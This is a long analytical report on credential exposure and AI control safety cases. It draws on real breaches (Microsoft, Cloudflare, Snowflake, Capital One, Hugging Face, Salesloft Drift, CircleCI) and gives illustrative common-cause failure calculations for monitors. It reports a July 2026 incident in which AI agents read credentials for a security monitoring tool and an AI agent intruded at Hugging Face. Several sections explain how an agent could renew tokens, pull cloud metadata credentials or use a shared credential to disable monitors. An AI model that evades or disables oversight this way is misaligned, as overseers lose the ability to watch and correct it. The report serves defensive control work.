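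Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses about the theft, but by the end of the Board's review still did not know how or when the group had obtained the key. It suspects a link to an earlier intrusion by the same group, between April and August 2021, but has no specific evidence for one. If the suspicion is right, the group took the key after its planned retirement date and could still use it for about two more years.

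Microsoft revoked the key too late to prevent the damage. The known access began on May 15. The State Department noticed it on June 15, through a log that came only with a more expensive licence, and told Microsoft the next day. Microsoft invalidated the key on June 24, and by June 27 it had cleared its other systems of credentials derived from the key. By then the group had downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

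A long lifetime also makes a theft harder to investigate. The Board recommends that cloud providers keep records of access to such a key while it is in use and for at least two years after it expires. For a key in use from 2016 to 2023, that means about nine years of logs.

### Cloudflare's four missed credentials

Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, had a different problem. It knew that intruders had stolen credentials and tried to replace them all. In October 2023 it traced an attack on its systems to a breach at Okta, its login provider. Zaman, Ferreira and colleagues, in *How Cloudflare mitigated yet another Okta compromise*, reported that a prompt response had contained the attack. But out of thousands of leaked credentials, Cloudflare had missed four, because staff mistakenly believed that nobody was using them. Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas, in *Thanksgiving 2023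 security incident*, list what they opened:

- A token for an outside service, Moveworks, gave remote access to Cloudflare's Atlassian system, which held its internal wiki and bug database.
- A service account for another outside product, Smartsheet, had administrator rights over the bug database.
- A third credential opened the system where Cloudflare kept its source code.
- The fourth opened a cloud environment for Cloudflare's app marketplace, which was cut off from customer data and the company's global network.

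The intruder began trying these credentials on November 14, nearly four weeks after the Okta breach, and got into the Atlassian system the next day. On November 16 the intruder used the Smartsheet account to create a new account that looked like an ordinary employee's. The new account would have preserved the intruder's access if Cloudflare had removed the Smartsheet account.

An automatic alert reached the security team at 16:00 on November 23. The team disabled the Smartsheet account 35 minutes later and found the new account 48 minutes after that. This was a fast response for a holiday weekend, but the intruder had also installed remote-control software on the server, and the last known activity came the next morning, almost 19 hours after the alert. Removing an intruder's access can therefore take much longer than disabling a credential.

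The intruder viewed 120 of Cloudflare's nearly 12,000 code repositories and copied 76 of them to the Atlassian server, but failed to get into the global network or customer systems. Prince and colleagues credit access controls, firewall rules and physical security keys for limiting the breach. Even so, Cloudflare replaced more than 5,000 credentials and examined 4,893 systems, and the clean-up was the company's highest priority for over a month.

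Believing that a credential is unused is a reason to revoke it. Revoking it disrupts nothing if the belief is correct. If something does break, the owner finds out who was using the credential, which is annoying but better than learning it from an intruder.

### Old passwords at Snowflake's customers

Snowflake hosts databases for other companies. From at least April 14, 2024, a criminal group used stolen passwords to log in to Snowflake customers' databases and take data to sell or use for extortion. Mandiant and Snowflake notified roughly 165 organisations that might have been exposed, according to TechTarget. Computer Weekly's *More than 160 Snowflake customers hit in targeted data theft spree* names Santander and Ticketmaster among the victims.

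The passwords belonged to users at the customer companies, and most were stolen by infostealers, malware that collects saved logins from an infected computer. Some of the infected machines belonged to contractors who also used them for personal activities. Mandiant dated some of the infections to 2020. According to SecurityWeek, Mandiant found that about 80% of the accounts had a prior credential exposure. In many cases, the customers had not changed the passwords for as long as four years. Any reasonable expiry policy would have invalidated a password stolen in 2020 before it could be used in 2024.

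The affected accounts also did not require a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, and the customers had not restricted logins to trusted network locations. Either measure could have stopped an outsider even with a valid password. Both are less useful against a lab's own agents, because an agent already works from a trusted location and it's hard to demand a code from a phone when the legitimate user is an automated job. Labs therefore have to rely more on expiry and narrow scope for the credentials their agents might find.

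### How many leaked secrets still work

Counts of leaked secrets are alarming but hard to interpret. GitGuardian detected 28.6 million new secrets in public code on GitHub in 2025. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) warns that the company's figures are a vendor's measurement, not a census, and that detecting a secret does not establish that it works. The number of secrets detected can far exceed the number that work. *Vulnerabilities, Secrets and Misconfiguration in the Highest-Exposure Docker Hub Images* (2026) reports that a scanner flagged secrets in 76.9% of the software images it examined, but only three of 1,100 sampled detections were plausible live credentials.

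Demir and colleagues avoided this problem by checking each candidate with the service that had issued it. Of about 2 million candidates, 1,748 worked. The researchers covered only 14 services, so the true number is higher. The working keys had been publicly visible for 12 months on average, and the longest for 60 months, as far back as they looked. The 119 working GitHub tokens opened 9,720 code repositories, and one token alone opened 3,496.

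The researchers then told the owners, which tested whether detection leads to revocation. Within two weeks, the number of keys visible on the websites fell by half, from 1,405 to 706, but the number that still worked fell by only 26%, from 1,175 to 865. Many owners had taken the key off the page without disabling it, so anyone who had already copied it could still use it. After 172 days, 660 keys still worked, more than half of the original 1,175.

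GitGuardian's own follow-up supports this. Of the secrets it confirmed as valid in 2022, 64% still worked four years later. The figure for secrets from 2025 was 77%. If the two groups are comparable, most secrets revoked within four years are revoked in the first, and a secret that still works after a year has about a five in six chance of working for another three.

Frontier labs make the same mistakes. In 2025 an employee of xAI, which develops the Grok models, left an API key in a public GitHub repository. GitGuardian detected the key almost immediately and alerted the employee on March 2, but KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that the key still worked on April 30. It gave access to at least 60 private or specially trained models, some of them apparently trained on data from SpaceX and Tesla. The repository was removed within hours after GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team.

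Labs can also import other people's keys in training data. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets*, by Ayrey, describes Truffle Security's search of public datasets on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. The search found 221,303 working credentials, including 742 for OpenAI's services and 26 for Anthropic's. Someone had pasted one key into a ChatGPT conversation, and it ended up in 1,131 datasets. Deleting all those copies is unrealistic, but revoking the key would disable them all. Until the owners revoke their leaked keys, an agent that helps prepare training data may handle live keys as part of its normal work.

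### Short-lived tokens with long-lived access behind them

If a lab replaces all its agents' static keys with one-hour tokens but lets an agent exchange its token for a new one before it expires, without limit, the agent can keep its access for months. The 30-minute average then no longer applies, though expiry still protects against someone finding a copy of a token in a log a week later.

Renewal is still useful because the lab can refuse it. If the token service checks a list of approved agents before each renewal, the lab can remove an agent from the list and its token will expire within the hour. This limits the time needed to withdraw access, but not the time needed to detect a problem and decide what to do, and those were the slow steps in the State Department's case and at xAI.

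A better arrangement gives the whole task a deadline. The lab might allow renewals for eight hours before requiring a new approval, and have the job scheduler request the renewals so that they stop when the job does. This is awkward for long training runs, where an approval that lapses overnight could lose three weeks of work. A lab could give such runs a longer deadline and a narrower scope. It also has to prevent an agent from getting a new credential some other way, such as by creating an account, as Cloudflare's intruder did, or by requesting a temporary one from the cloud machine it runs on.

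Short-lived login tokens would not have helped in the Microsoft case, because the thief held the key that signs new ones. The Board recommended replacing signing keys automatically. Monthly replacement, for example, would cut the average exposure of a stolen key to about 15 days. The Board also recommended separate keys for each customer, which would limit what one theft could open, and keeping keys in isolated systems, such as dedicated hardware, where they are harder to steal.

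The Board also recommends what it calls stateful tokens. The provider records each token in a database when issuing it, and later accepts only tokens that appear there. A token forged with the stolen key would have a valid signature but no record, so the provider would reject it. Google rebuilt much of its identity system this way after Chinese hackers attacked it in 2009. The method doesn't work for outside services that rely on the provider's logins, and an agent that could write to the database could presumably add a record for its own forged token.

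Moving to short-lived credentials therefore concentrates risk in the systems that issue them. Help Net Security describes attackers extracting dozens of powerful credentials from company vaults in a single session. Short-lived credentials are still better than static keys scattered across thousands of files, which nobody can find or revoke. But a lab has to protect the issuing system from its AI agents at least as carefully as it protects anything the tokens give access to.

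A control safety case has to consider the longest time an agent could keep access by any means, including renewals, new accounts and signing keys. The lab can partly test this by cancelling a test agent's credentials without warning, waiting until the last token should have expired, and checking what the agent can still open.

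## Cloud metadata services that hand credentials to workloads

Revoking an agent's credentials achieves little if the agent can get new ones from the machine it runs on. Many cloud machines have a metadata service, an address that programs on the machine can query for information about it, often including temporary credentials. These services let cloud customers avoid many static keys, but they can also give an agent access that nobody intended.

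### How a machine gets its identity

Suppose a lab rents a cloud machine to run a program that saves its results in cloud storage. The program needs a credential for the storage service. An engineer could save a password on the machine, but a lab may have thousands of machines, and someone would have to copy, protect and replace the password on each one.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) avoids this with a machine identity called a role. An administrator decides what the role may do, such as writing to one storage folder, and attaches it to the machine. When a program on that machine needs access, it requests a temporary credential for the role from the metadata service. The storage service then checks that credential against the role's permissions. When the credential is about to expire, the program requests another. AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF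 vulnerabilities* explains that customers no longer have to write credentials into their programs or distribute them by hand. Many common tools make the request automatically, so a developer may not know that it happens.

For about ten years, AWS's service answered these requests without requiring proof of identity. Requiring a password would have brought back the original problem of storing one on the machine. AWS relied on the network instead, since only software running on the machine could contact the service directly. This design is reasonable if the customer chose all the software and it does only what the customer intended.

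### When the machine runs an agent's code

Coding agents don't fit that assumption, because their job is to write new programs and run them. The metadata service can't distinguish these programs from ones an engineer installed, so if the agent's code can reach the service, it can obtain the machine's role. Nobody needs to have granted that role to the agent, because an administrator already granted it to the machine, perhaps long before the lab ran any agents there.

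The role can also grant much more access than the agent's task requires. In a Kubernetes cluster, containers run in small groups called pods, on machines called nodes. *State of Cloud Security* (2024), by the monitoring company Datadog, points out that a node often runs dozens of applications and that, by default, a single compromised pod could steal the node's credentials. An agent in that pod that only needs to read one folder could then do anything the node's credentials allow.

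Access through a metadata service is easier to overlook than a key saved in a file. The credential may not be stored on disk, so a search for saved keys could find nothing. A review of the agent's own permissions wouldn't show it either. If the agent used the machine's role, the cloud provider's logs would name the role rather than the agent, and the request would come from a machine that normally uses that role.

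Metadata services can also undermine the fidelity premise. A container that a red team tests on a laptop has no cloud metadata service to contact, but the same container on a cloud machine may have one. Two cloud machines with identical software can also differ if one has a role that grants more permissions.

### Capital One in 2019

In March 2019 Paige Thompson, a former Amazon engineer, carried out the best-known theft of credentials from a metadata service and used them to copy data that the bank Capital One kept on AWS. Capital One estimates that the breach affected about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada. Most of the data came from credit card applications, but it also included about 140,000 US Social Security numbers and about 1 million Canadian Social Insurance numbers.

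The credential belonged to the role of a web application firewall, a program that filters requests to a website. According to the Justice Department's *Complaint for Violation of 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(2)* (2019), a mistake in the firewall's settings let outside commands reach the server and run there. Thompson could therefore obtain the role's credentials over the internet, though they were meant only for software on the machine. Krebs on Security (2019) identified the metadata service as the source of the credentials and reported that the role could list and read every file in the bank's storage folders.

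A firewall has little need for such access, and this one appears from Capital One's logs to have hardly used it. The role did not ordinarily list the storage folders. Between January 1 and July 20, 2019, it opened one of the stolen files only once, when Thompson copied it. A narrower role would probably have worked just as well in normal operation, and it would have made the stolen credential far less useful.

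Credential expiry did little to hinder Thompson, who listed the folders on March 22 and again on April 21. AWS describes the credentials from its metadata service as temporary and frequently rotated, but a file from April 21 contained a command for obtaining them, so an expired one was easy to replace. Capital One learned of the theft from an outsider's email on July 17, nearly four months after it began.

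Capital One was one of many victims. According to the federal appeals court ruling in *United States of America v. Paige A. Thompson* (Ninth Circuit, 2025), Thompson obtained credentials from at least 200 organisations and stole data from at least 30. The ruling does not explain the difference, but some of the others may have had roles with narrower permissions, since Thompson could download data only where the credentials allowed it. Thompson also used stolen credentials to start new servers in customers' accounts, mined cryptocurrency on them, and deleted the evidence from the companies' logs. The deletion matters for the independence premise because investigators would need those records.

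The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, fined Capital One $80 million for moving important systems to the cloud without first setting up effective ways to assess the risks, and for failing to correct the deficiencies promptly (OCC, 2020). The bank also paid $190 million to settle with customers, according to the Associated Press (*A former tech worker was sentenced to probation and time served*, 2022).

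People disagreed about how much Amazon was to blame. In a letter quoted in CyberScoop's *Amazon Web Services finds no ‘significant issues’ at other companies*, AWS's security chief blamed the firewall's settings and permissions that were "likely broader than intended", both of which Capital One had chosen. According to *Wyden and Warren to FTC*, from Ron Wyden's Senate office, Senators Wyden and Elizabeth Warren asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Amazon, arguing that its competitors had dealt with this kind of attack several years earlier. Both sides were partly right, because AWS's design made it easier for an outsider to get the credential and Capital One had decided what the credential gave access to.

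### What Amazon's second version changed

AWS released a second version of the service in November 2019. A program now has to request a session token from the service and include it in every later request. The token request takes a form that misconfigured firewalls rarely pass on. The service also refuses to issue a token if the request carries the header that proxies usually add, and by default the reply containing the token cannot travel beyond the machine. AWS says these measures block the vast majority of the mistakes and flaws that let outsiders reach the service, so they would probably have stopped the Capital One theft.

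The protections in the second version of AWS's instance metadata service (IMDSv2) do much less against code that is already running on the machine. The service checks whether a request really comes from the machine, and requests from an agent's code running there pass that check. AWS presents it as a convenience that customers don't have to deliver the session token to their software, because the software can get one for itself, but an agent's code can get one the same way.

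Containers are a partial exception. Traffic from a container may take one more network step than traffic from the machine itself, so the default limit on how far the reply can travel may keep the container from getting a token. But some containerised programs need the metadata service, and AWS's *Configure instance metadata options for new instances* advises customers to allow a second step on machines that will host containers. This also opens the service to any agent in a container on the same machine, unless something else blocks access.

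### Wiz's warning at Hugging Face

In 2024, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz showed that an AI platform could have this problem. Hugging Face lets customers upload models and run them on its shared servers. Some model files can contain code that runs when a server loads them, so the platform ran customers' code by design. Wiz uploaded a model that gave its researchers control of the environment where the model ran.

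From there they obtained credentials from the metadata service. These were presumably temporary, like those in the Capital One case, and according to Wiz they helped the researchers explore the wider environment. Common misconfigurations in the Kubernetes cluster then let them reach other customers' models, datasets and applications. Wiz also found, by a separate route, that it could overwrite any image in a container registry that served all of Hugging Face's customers. An attacker could have used that to plant malicious software in other people's applications.

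An agent's sandbox in a lab is much like one of those uploaded models, since it runs code that the operator did not write and cannot fully vouch for. The Wiz researchers' success shows what the infrastructure would have allowed, but it isn't evidence of what an agent would choose to do, because the researchers were people carrying out a plan. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face also involved a metadata service, and the intruder was an AI agent.

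Wiz recommended using the second version of Amazon's service, with the network hop limit set so that pods cannot obtain their node's role, according to ITPro's *A new Hugging Face vulnerability could spell trouble*. Wiz's head of research, Shir Tamari, told CTech that "isolation is the key" for anyone who runs users' models in a shared environment (CTech's *Wiz uncovers security flaws at AI-as-a-Service platform Hugging Face*). Hugging Face announced a partnership with Wiz and said it had begun using Wiz's products to look for vulnerabilities and unsafe cloud settings. Such products can detect that a pod can reach its node's credentials, but someone still has to block the route, as Hugging Face later did.

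### Defences and how common they are

The most direct defence is to stop the agent's code from contacting the metadata service. A lab can do this with the network limit or with firewall rules on the machine. Switching the service off for the whole machine is riskier. According to an answer to *Are there any unintended side effects of disabling the EC2 instance metadata* on AWS's community forum, AWS's own monitoring and remote management tools would fail. Engineers could restore them by saving static credentials on the machine, which is what the service was meant to prevent. It's better to block the agent's container and leave the service available to the machine's own software.

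The programs in the other containers then need another source of credentials. All three large cloud providers let a customer give each workload on a Kubernetes cluster its own identity, so the program that writes backups can have a different role from the one that runs an agent's tests. Separate identities also help with attribution, because the logs identify the workload. But a separate identity doesn't remove access to the node's role, so the lab has to block that access as well.

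A third defence is to keep the machine's role narrow in case the block fails. This is hard to get right because permissions can have unexpected consequences. *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2025) gives the example of a ready-made AWS policy for marketplace purchases that looks harmless but can lead to full administrator access.

Some organisations also set up a data perimeter, a set of rules that accept a valid credential only if the request comes from an expected account or network. Thompson's requests came through anonymising services, so a well-configured perimeter could have rejected them. An agent that uses the role from the machine itself is already inside the perimeter, but the rules can still prevent it from copying data to a storage account outside the company.

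| Defence | Most recent figure from Datadog | Effect on an agent's code on the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Requiring version 2 | Half of AWS machines in 2025, up from 32% in 2024 | None, unless the network limit also shuts out the agent's container |
| Blocking pods from the node's role | None published | Closes the route |
| Separate identity for each workload | None published for Kubernetes | Helps only if the agent cannot also get the node's role |
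| Narrow roles | Over 18% of AWS machines had excessive permissions in 2024 | Limits what the agent gains |
| Data perimeter | 55% of organisations on AWS in 2026, up from 40% in 2025 | Can limit where data goes |

Requiring the second version of AWS's metadata service is the best-documented defence but helps least against an agent, and its adoption has depended heavily on defaults. Among Datadog's customers in 2024, 42% of recently started AWS machines required the second version, against 10% of those more than a year old. Yet 70% of all their AWS machines had used only the second version for the previous two weeks, so the owners could have required it without breaking anything. Frontier labs may do better or worse. According to AWS's *Instance Metadata Service (IMDS) v2*, the company is making the second version the default, though machines from before mid-2024 may still accept the first.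 Microsoft's and Google's clouds already enforced similar protections by default.

The closest published figures on separate identities are for the automated pipelines that build and release software. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) checked whether organisations that run these pipelines on GitHub's service had replaced static keys with short-lived credentials tied to the pipeline's identity. On AWS, 54% had done so completely, compared with 22% on Google Cloud and 5% on Azure. Adoption inside Kubernetes clusters could be quite different.

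Roles as broad as Capital One's were still common in 2024. Datadog found that 17.6% of AWS machines had excessive access to data, such as permission to list and read all the storage in an account. In 10% of AWS-managed Kubernetes clusters, the nodes had a dangerous role, such as one with full administrator access. On Google Cloud, a third of virtual machines had sensitive permissions through a default account. The share of organisations running machines in their AWS management account, where a single compromised workload can endanger the whole organisation, rose from 9% in 2025 to 14% in 2026.

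### Short-lived and always available

Metadata services issue short-lived credentials, which is why security guidance prefers them to static keys. But a short lifetime doesn't restrict who can get a credential. If any program on the machine can request one at any time, an agent there can keep replacing expired credentials and have access for as long as its code runs.

If the agent's code runs for a time T and each credential lasts for a time L, the agent can have access for up to:

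T + L

An agent that can keep fetching new credentials throughout a three-day task has access for 73 hours if each credential lasts one hour, and for a little over 72 hours if each lasts five minutes. Expiry is still useful because it limits how long the agent's last credential works after the lab stops the job, but it does not keep the agent out while the job is running.

A lab can also have poor credential hygiene without breaking the containment premise, for example by keeping a ten-year-old administrator password in a vault that no agent can open. A human thief might profit from that password. The premise breaks if an agent can request a credential for the same systems without permission, even one that lasts five minutes.

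Criminals have adapted to short-lived credentials. Datadog reports that the Shai-Hulud family of malware, which spreads through software packages, looks for these credentials in the metadata service as well as for saved keys. A coding agent that installs an infected package could thus expose the credentials for the machine's role, even if the agent has no hostile intent.

In a safety case, whether "all agent credentials expire within an hour" matters less than whether the agent can get new ones from the metadata service. The lab needs to test whether the service responds to requests from the exact place where the agent's code will run. If it does, the agent can access everything the machine's role can, and the red team should have that role when it tests the controls.

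## Credentials shared between systems, agents and overseers

The role of a cloud machine is a shared credential, because every program on the machine can use it. If one of those programs is an agent and another is the monitor that watches the agent, a single role can undermine several premises of a control safety case at once. Labs share credentials in different ways, and each threatens a different premise:

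- One credential may open several systems. This threatens the containment premise, because an agent that needs one of the systems can open the rest as well.
- Several agents may use one credential. This threatens the attribution premise, because the logs identify the credential and not the agent.
- Agents and the tools that watch them may get their credentials from the same source. This threatens the independence premise, because an agent that compromises the source can go on to the monitors.

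Fixing one kind of credential sharing can leave the others in place. Giving every agent its own token lets a lab tell the agents apart, but it doesn't protect the monitors if one administrator account can both issue the tokens and switch the monitors off.

### Reach as a graph

A graph shows a credential's full reach, which a list of its permissions doesn't. Each system is a point, and an arrow runs from system X to system Y if anyone who controls X can find a credential there that opens Y. The credential's reach is every system it opens directly, plus every system that can be reached from those by following the arrows.

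In an example with six systems, A to F, system A holds a saved credential for B, D holds one for E, and E holds one for F. C holds no credential for another system, and no other system holds one for C. The table shows which systems a thief can open with one stolen credential, first when each system accepts a different credential and then when B and D accept the same one.

| Stolen credential | Each system has its own | B and D share one |
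|---|---|---|
| A's | A, B (2) | A, B, D, E, F (5) |
| B's | B (1) | B, D, E, F (4) |
| C's | C (1) | C (1) |
| D's | D, E, F (3) | B, D, E, F (4) |
| E's | E, F (2) | E, F (2) |
| F's | F (1) | F (1) |
| Average | 1.7 | 2.8 |

The average rises by about 70%, but the change to A's credential is more worrying. It used to open two systems and now opens five, although nobody has changed anything on A. Suppose a lab gave an agent access to A, noticed B's saved credential there, and wrote a safety case covering both systems. Another team then sets up D and, to save time, lets it accept B's credential. The safety case now wrongly omits D, E and F, and the people who wrote it have no particular reason to check those systems.

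If the lab deleted the credential saved on A, A's own credential would open only one system, but the key that B and D share would still open four systems. Giving D its own credential would restore every figure in the middle column.

Drawing the graph's arrows is much harder than calculating reach from them, which a computer can do in moments. Each arrow depends on what people have saved on one system and what another system accepts, and usually no single team knows both. After the July 2026 incident, OpenAI warned that agents can combine credentials, permissions and vulnerabilities into routes that reviewers may miss if they assess each weakness separately.

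### The Salesloft Drift thefts of 2025

Drift is an AI chatbot, owned by the sales software company Salesloft, that companies put on their websites. Many customers had connected it to their Salesforce accounts, where they kept sales records and support cases. These connections used OAuth tokens, which let one service access a customer's account on another and act there without the customer's password.

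An intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025, according to Salesloft's *Trust Center*. The intruder then got into Drift's AWS cloud environment and took the tokens for its customers' connections. The intruder used these tokens to export data from Salesforce from August 8 until at least August 18, according to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). They included refresh tokens, which let a holder keep renewing access. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all the stolen tokens on August 20. Google's threat researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that they knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

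Giving each customer's connection its own tokens did not help here, because Drift's environment held all the tokens and an intruder there could collect them all. On the graph, that environment is one point with hundreds of arrows leaving it. A lab has the same problem if it issues a separate token to every agent but keeps all the tokens in one readable folder.

Larsen and colleagues concluded that the intruder mainly wanted more credentials and had searched the data stolen from Salesforce for AWS keys, passwords and tokens for Snowflake databases. They also found that the intruder had used tokens for a different Drift product to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. They advised customers to treat every token that Drift held as potentially compromised.

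Cloudflare was among the victims. Cloudflare (2025) reports that the intruder first logged in to its Salesforce account on August 12 with a stolen Drift credential, then exported the text of its support cases on August 17 in just over three minutes. Customers sometimes paste passwords or keys into support cases, and Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text. It replaced them all and saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

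The credential was revoked three days after this export, and Cloudflare learned of the problem only on August 23. The company has since begun replacing the secrets for its outside services every week. About four and a half days passed between the first login and the main export, so a weekly schedule would have had roughly a two in three chance of replacing the credential in between. That might not have prevented the export, because the intruder could have taken the new credential from Drift too, or worked faster.

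Someone tried a stolen Drift token on the Salesforce account of Okta, the login provider. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* explains that the attempt failed because the account accepted connections only from approved network addresses. A restriction like this can stop an outsider from using a stolen credential that is still valid. Separation also helped inside Salesloft, where Mandiant's investigation found no evidence of more than limited reconnaissance in the company's main application and verified that the application was separate from Drift.

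### Many agents under one name

During the Drift thefts, the intruder used the Drift integration's credential, so customers' logs showed the intruder as the integration. Investigators could often still tell the two apart because genuine Drift traffic came from a known list of network addresses. Salesloft told its partners to treat a successful login from any other address as suspect.

A lab has fewer such clues if its agents share a credential, as many of OpenAI's research workloads did before July 2026. The agents may run the same software on the same cluster and make similar requests all day. Suppose 40 agents use one token to edit a code repository, and the repository's log shows that one of them deleted a security test, but not which one. The lab can stop them all and lose their work, or let a possibly hostile agent continue while it investigates.

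Clymer and colleagues' strict policy is to withdraw every AI system after one clear attempt at catastrophe. If all the agents run on the same model, it makes little difference which copy was responsible, but the lab still has to know that an agent was responsible and which model it ran on. A shared token makes both harder to establish, and a lab that is unsure will probably hesitate to withdraw everything.

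Investigators can sometimes use other records to identify which agent sent a request. If the lab stores each agent's commands somewhere the agents cannot edit, investigators can look for the command that matches the request. This works well for one unusual request at a quiet time, but badly if 40 agents send thousands of similar requests an hour, or if one of them has passed the token to a program that nobody is recording. Giving each agent separate credentials takes less work than reconstructing events afterwards, because the log then records which agent's credential was used for each request.

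### Common-cause failure

Labs often plan to use several monitors, so that one catches what another misses. Safety engineers call this redundancy and have known for decades that it can fail if the components have something in common. Rausand and Lundteigen define common-cause failures as events in which several things fail because of a shared cause (*Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*). The nuclear industry pioneered the study of these failures, beginning with a US reactor safety study in 1975.

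The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Common-Cause Failure Database and Analysis System* sets out the mathematics. If A and B are the failures of two safety systems, and the failures are independent, the probability of both is:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

If the failures are dependent, the true probability is often higher than this product. When it is, an engineer who multiplies anyway will overestimate the plant's reliability.

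The following numbers are illustrative. One monitor misses 5% of an agent's bad actions and another misses 10%. If they are independent, both miss 0.5%. Now suppose that both monitors depend on one administrator credential, and that for any given bad action there is a 1% chance that the agent has already stolen the credential and disabled them. The share that gets past both is:

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.01495, or about 1.5%

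This is three times as high as before, and about two thirds of it comes from the credential. The next table compares ways of improving on it.

| Arrangement (illustrative) | Bad actions that every monitor misses |
|---|---|
| Two monitors, no risk from credentials | 0.5% |
| Two monitors on one credential | 1.5% |
| The same, with each monitor missing half as much | 1.1% |
| The same as the second row, plus a third monitor that misses 10% | 1.05% |
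| Two monitors on separate credentials, each with a 1% risk of theft | 0.65% |

Better monitors and extra monitors both help, but neither can bring the figure below 1% while all the monitors depend on one credential. Separating the credentials lowers it more than either, without any improvement in the monitors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission likewise notes that removing the root causes of machinery failures makes each component more reliable but does not necessarily reduce the fraction of failures that are common-cause. The 0.65% figure assumes that the two thefts are independent, but an agent that can steal one credential may well be able to steal the other.

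The difference is much larger if serious damage takes several steps. Suppose an agent has to carry out two bad actions unnoticed. If the monitors' misses are independent, the chance of that is 0.5% of 0.5%, or 0.0025%. With the shared credential it is still about 1%, because an agent that has disabled the monitors can take any number of steps unnoticed. The shared credential makes the two-step attack about 400 times more likely to go unnoticed, compared with three times for a single action. Many of the outcomes that control is meant to prevent, such as the theft of model weights, would probably take more than one step.

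Failures at nuclear plants illustrate how such dependence arises. In one case the Commission describes, two feedwater pumps failed because air had collected in the pipe that supplied them. A third pump, which drew from the side of the same pipe instead of the top, kept working. The pumps were not defective, so testing each one separately would have missed the problem. In another case, a cooling pump overheated because somebody had misaligned it and its motor, and a second pump failed for the same reason eleven days later. The Commission uses that case to illustrate how supposedly separate machines can be coupled when one team maintains them all.

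Two monitors in a lab can run different software on different machines and still get their credentials from the same place. One engineer can also hold administrator accounts for both, so that a single compromised laptop gives access to both monitors.

If engineers know that two pumps need the same power supply, they include the loss of that supply as a separate failure in their model of the plant. For failures from dependencies that nobody has modelled explicitly, they use a statistical allowance. In the Commission's stricter usage, only these count as common-cause failures. The most common method is the beta-factor model, which Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat describe as the de facto choice because the safety standard IEC 61508 considers it. Beta is the fraction of a component's failures whose cause also makes its partners fail. If two similar monitors each miss 10% of bad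 actions and beta is 10%, both miss 1.8% of bad actions, 1% from a shared cause and 0.8% from independent misses. Multiplying the two miss rates would give only 1%.

A control safety case should both include every known shared credential explicitly, as in the calculation above, and add an allowance for those the lab has failed to notice. The allowance is difficult to choose because labs do not seem to have a record for AI monitors comparable to the Commission's database, which covers failures at US commercial nuclear plants since 1980. Even a good record might mislead, because the control literature assumes an agent that would search for a fault that disables all the monitors, and equipment in a nuclear plant does not do this. A shared credential that has caused no trouble in ten years might therefore cause trouble in the first week that a capable and hostile agent can find it.

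In the Drift thefts, the intruder deleted the export jobs that had copied the data, but Larsen and colleagues report that this did not affect the logs, and Cloudflare was able to use them to reconstruct the theft. Presumably the logs were independent of the stolen tokens, which could manage jobs but could not alter Salesforce's records. An intruder with an administrator's credential for both the jobs and the logs might have left much less evidence.

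### CircleCI in January 2023

CircleCI runs automated pipelines that build, test and release its customers' software. To release software, a pipeline needs credentials for the customer's other systems, such as keys and tokens for code repositories and cloud accounts. Many customers therefore stored these credentials with CircleCI.

On December 16, 2022, malware infected the laptop of a CircleCI engineer. CircleCI (2023) reports that the intruder stole a single sign-on session, the record of a login that gives access to many services at once. The engineer had already completed a second identity check, so the stolen session was treated as fully verified. The engineer could generate access tokens for live systems as part of the job, and the intruder used that access to get into some of the databases that held customers' secrets. The intruder took the data on December 22. It was encrypted, but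 the intruder had also taken encryption keys from a running program.

CircleCI first learned of a problem on December 29, when a customer reported suspicious activity. It shut off the engineer's access on January 4, nineteen days after the infection and thirteen days after the theft. That evening it told every customer to replace "any and all secrets" it stored for them, according to the email reproduced in The Pragmatic Engineer's *CircleCI's unnoticed holiday security breach* (2023).

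How quickly the secrets stopped working depended on who could replace them. CircleCI revoked the tokens for its own service within two days. With Atlassian's help, it replaced all its customers' tokens for Bitbucket, a code repository service, in under four hours. Replacing the GitHub tokens took a week, partly because GitHub limited how fast CircleCI could send requests, even after raising the limit. CircleCI could only help notify the owners of AWS keys, and those notifications were not complete until January 12.

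The customers had to replace everything else themselves. The UK Ministry of Justice's *Incident on 2023-01-05* (2023) records that the ministry's hosting team, which used CircleCI to release software, needed about four weeks to finish repairs. CircleCI could not tell whether the intruder had used stolen keys on other systems, because any such use would be recorded only in those systems' logs. By the time CircleCI published its report, fewer than five customers had told it of such access.

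This was a particularly broad common-cause failure. One infected laptop forced unrelated CircleCI customers to respond, including some who may have managed their own systems well. The low number of reported intrusions is reassuring, but customers would have had difficulty detecting misuse, and some may have found it later or not at all.

### The debate about central secrets managers

Critics of centralisation can point to both incidents. A secrets manager gathers scattered credentials in one place, and single sign-on turns many logins into one, so an intruder who gets into either has much less searching to do. Encryption offers limited protection, because a service that hands out usable secrets has to be able to decrypt them, and CircleCI's intruder took what was needed to decrypt them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents read credentials for the company's security monitoring tool from a central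 secrets manager, the kind of shared source that the independence premise is supposed to rule out.

Defenders reply that scattered credentials are more likely to leak and far harder to replace, and the same incidents support this argument. Salesloft could invalidate the affected OAuth tokens for all its Drift customers by changing keys that it managed centrally. Customers who had connected Drift to other services with their own API keys had to revoke each key themselves at the other service. Salesloft was still urging them to do so in September, after the OAuth tokens had stopped working. CircleCI could end all of one engineer's access in a single step, and less than two hours later it removed nearly every employee's access to its live systems. This would have taken much longer without central control of logins.

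Central systems also make better records possible. After the breach, CircleCI gave all its customers, including those on free plans, access to audit logs. It also let customers check when they had last changed a stored secret, and it published a script that listed the secrets they needed to replace. Nobody can reliably compile such a list for keys that engineers have pasted into files over several years.

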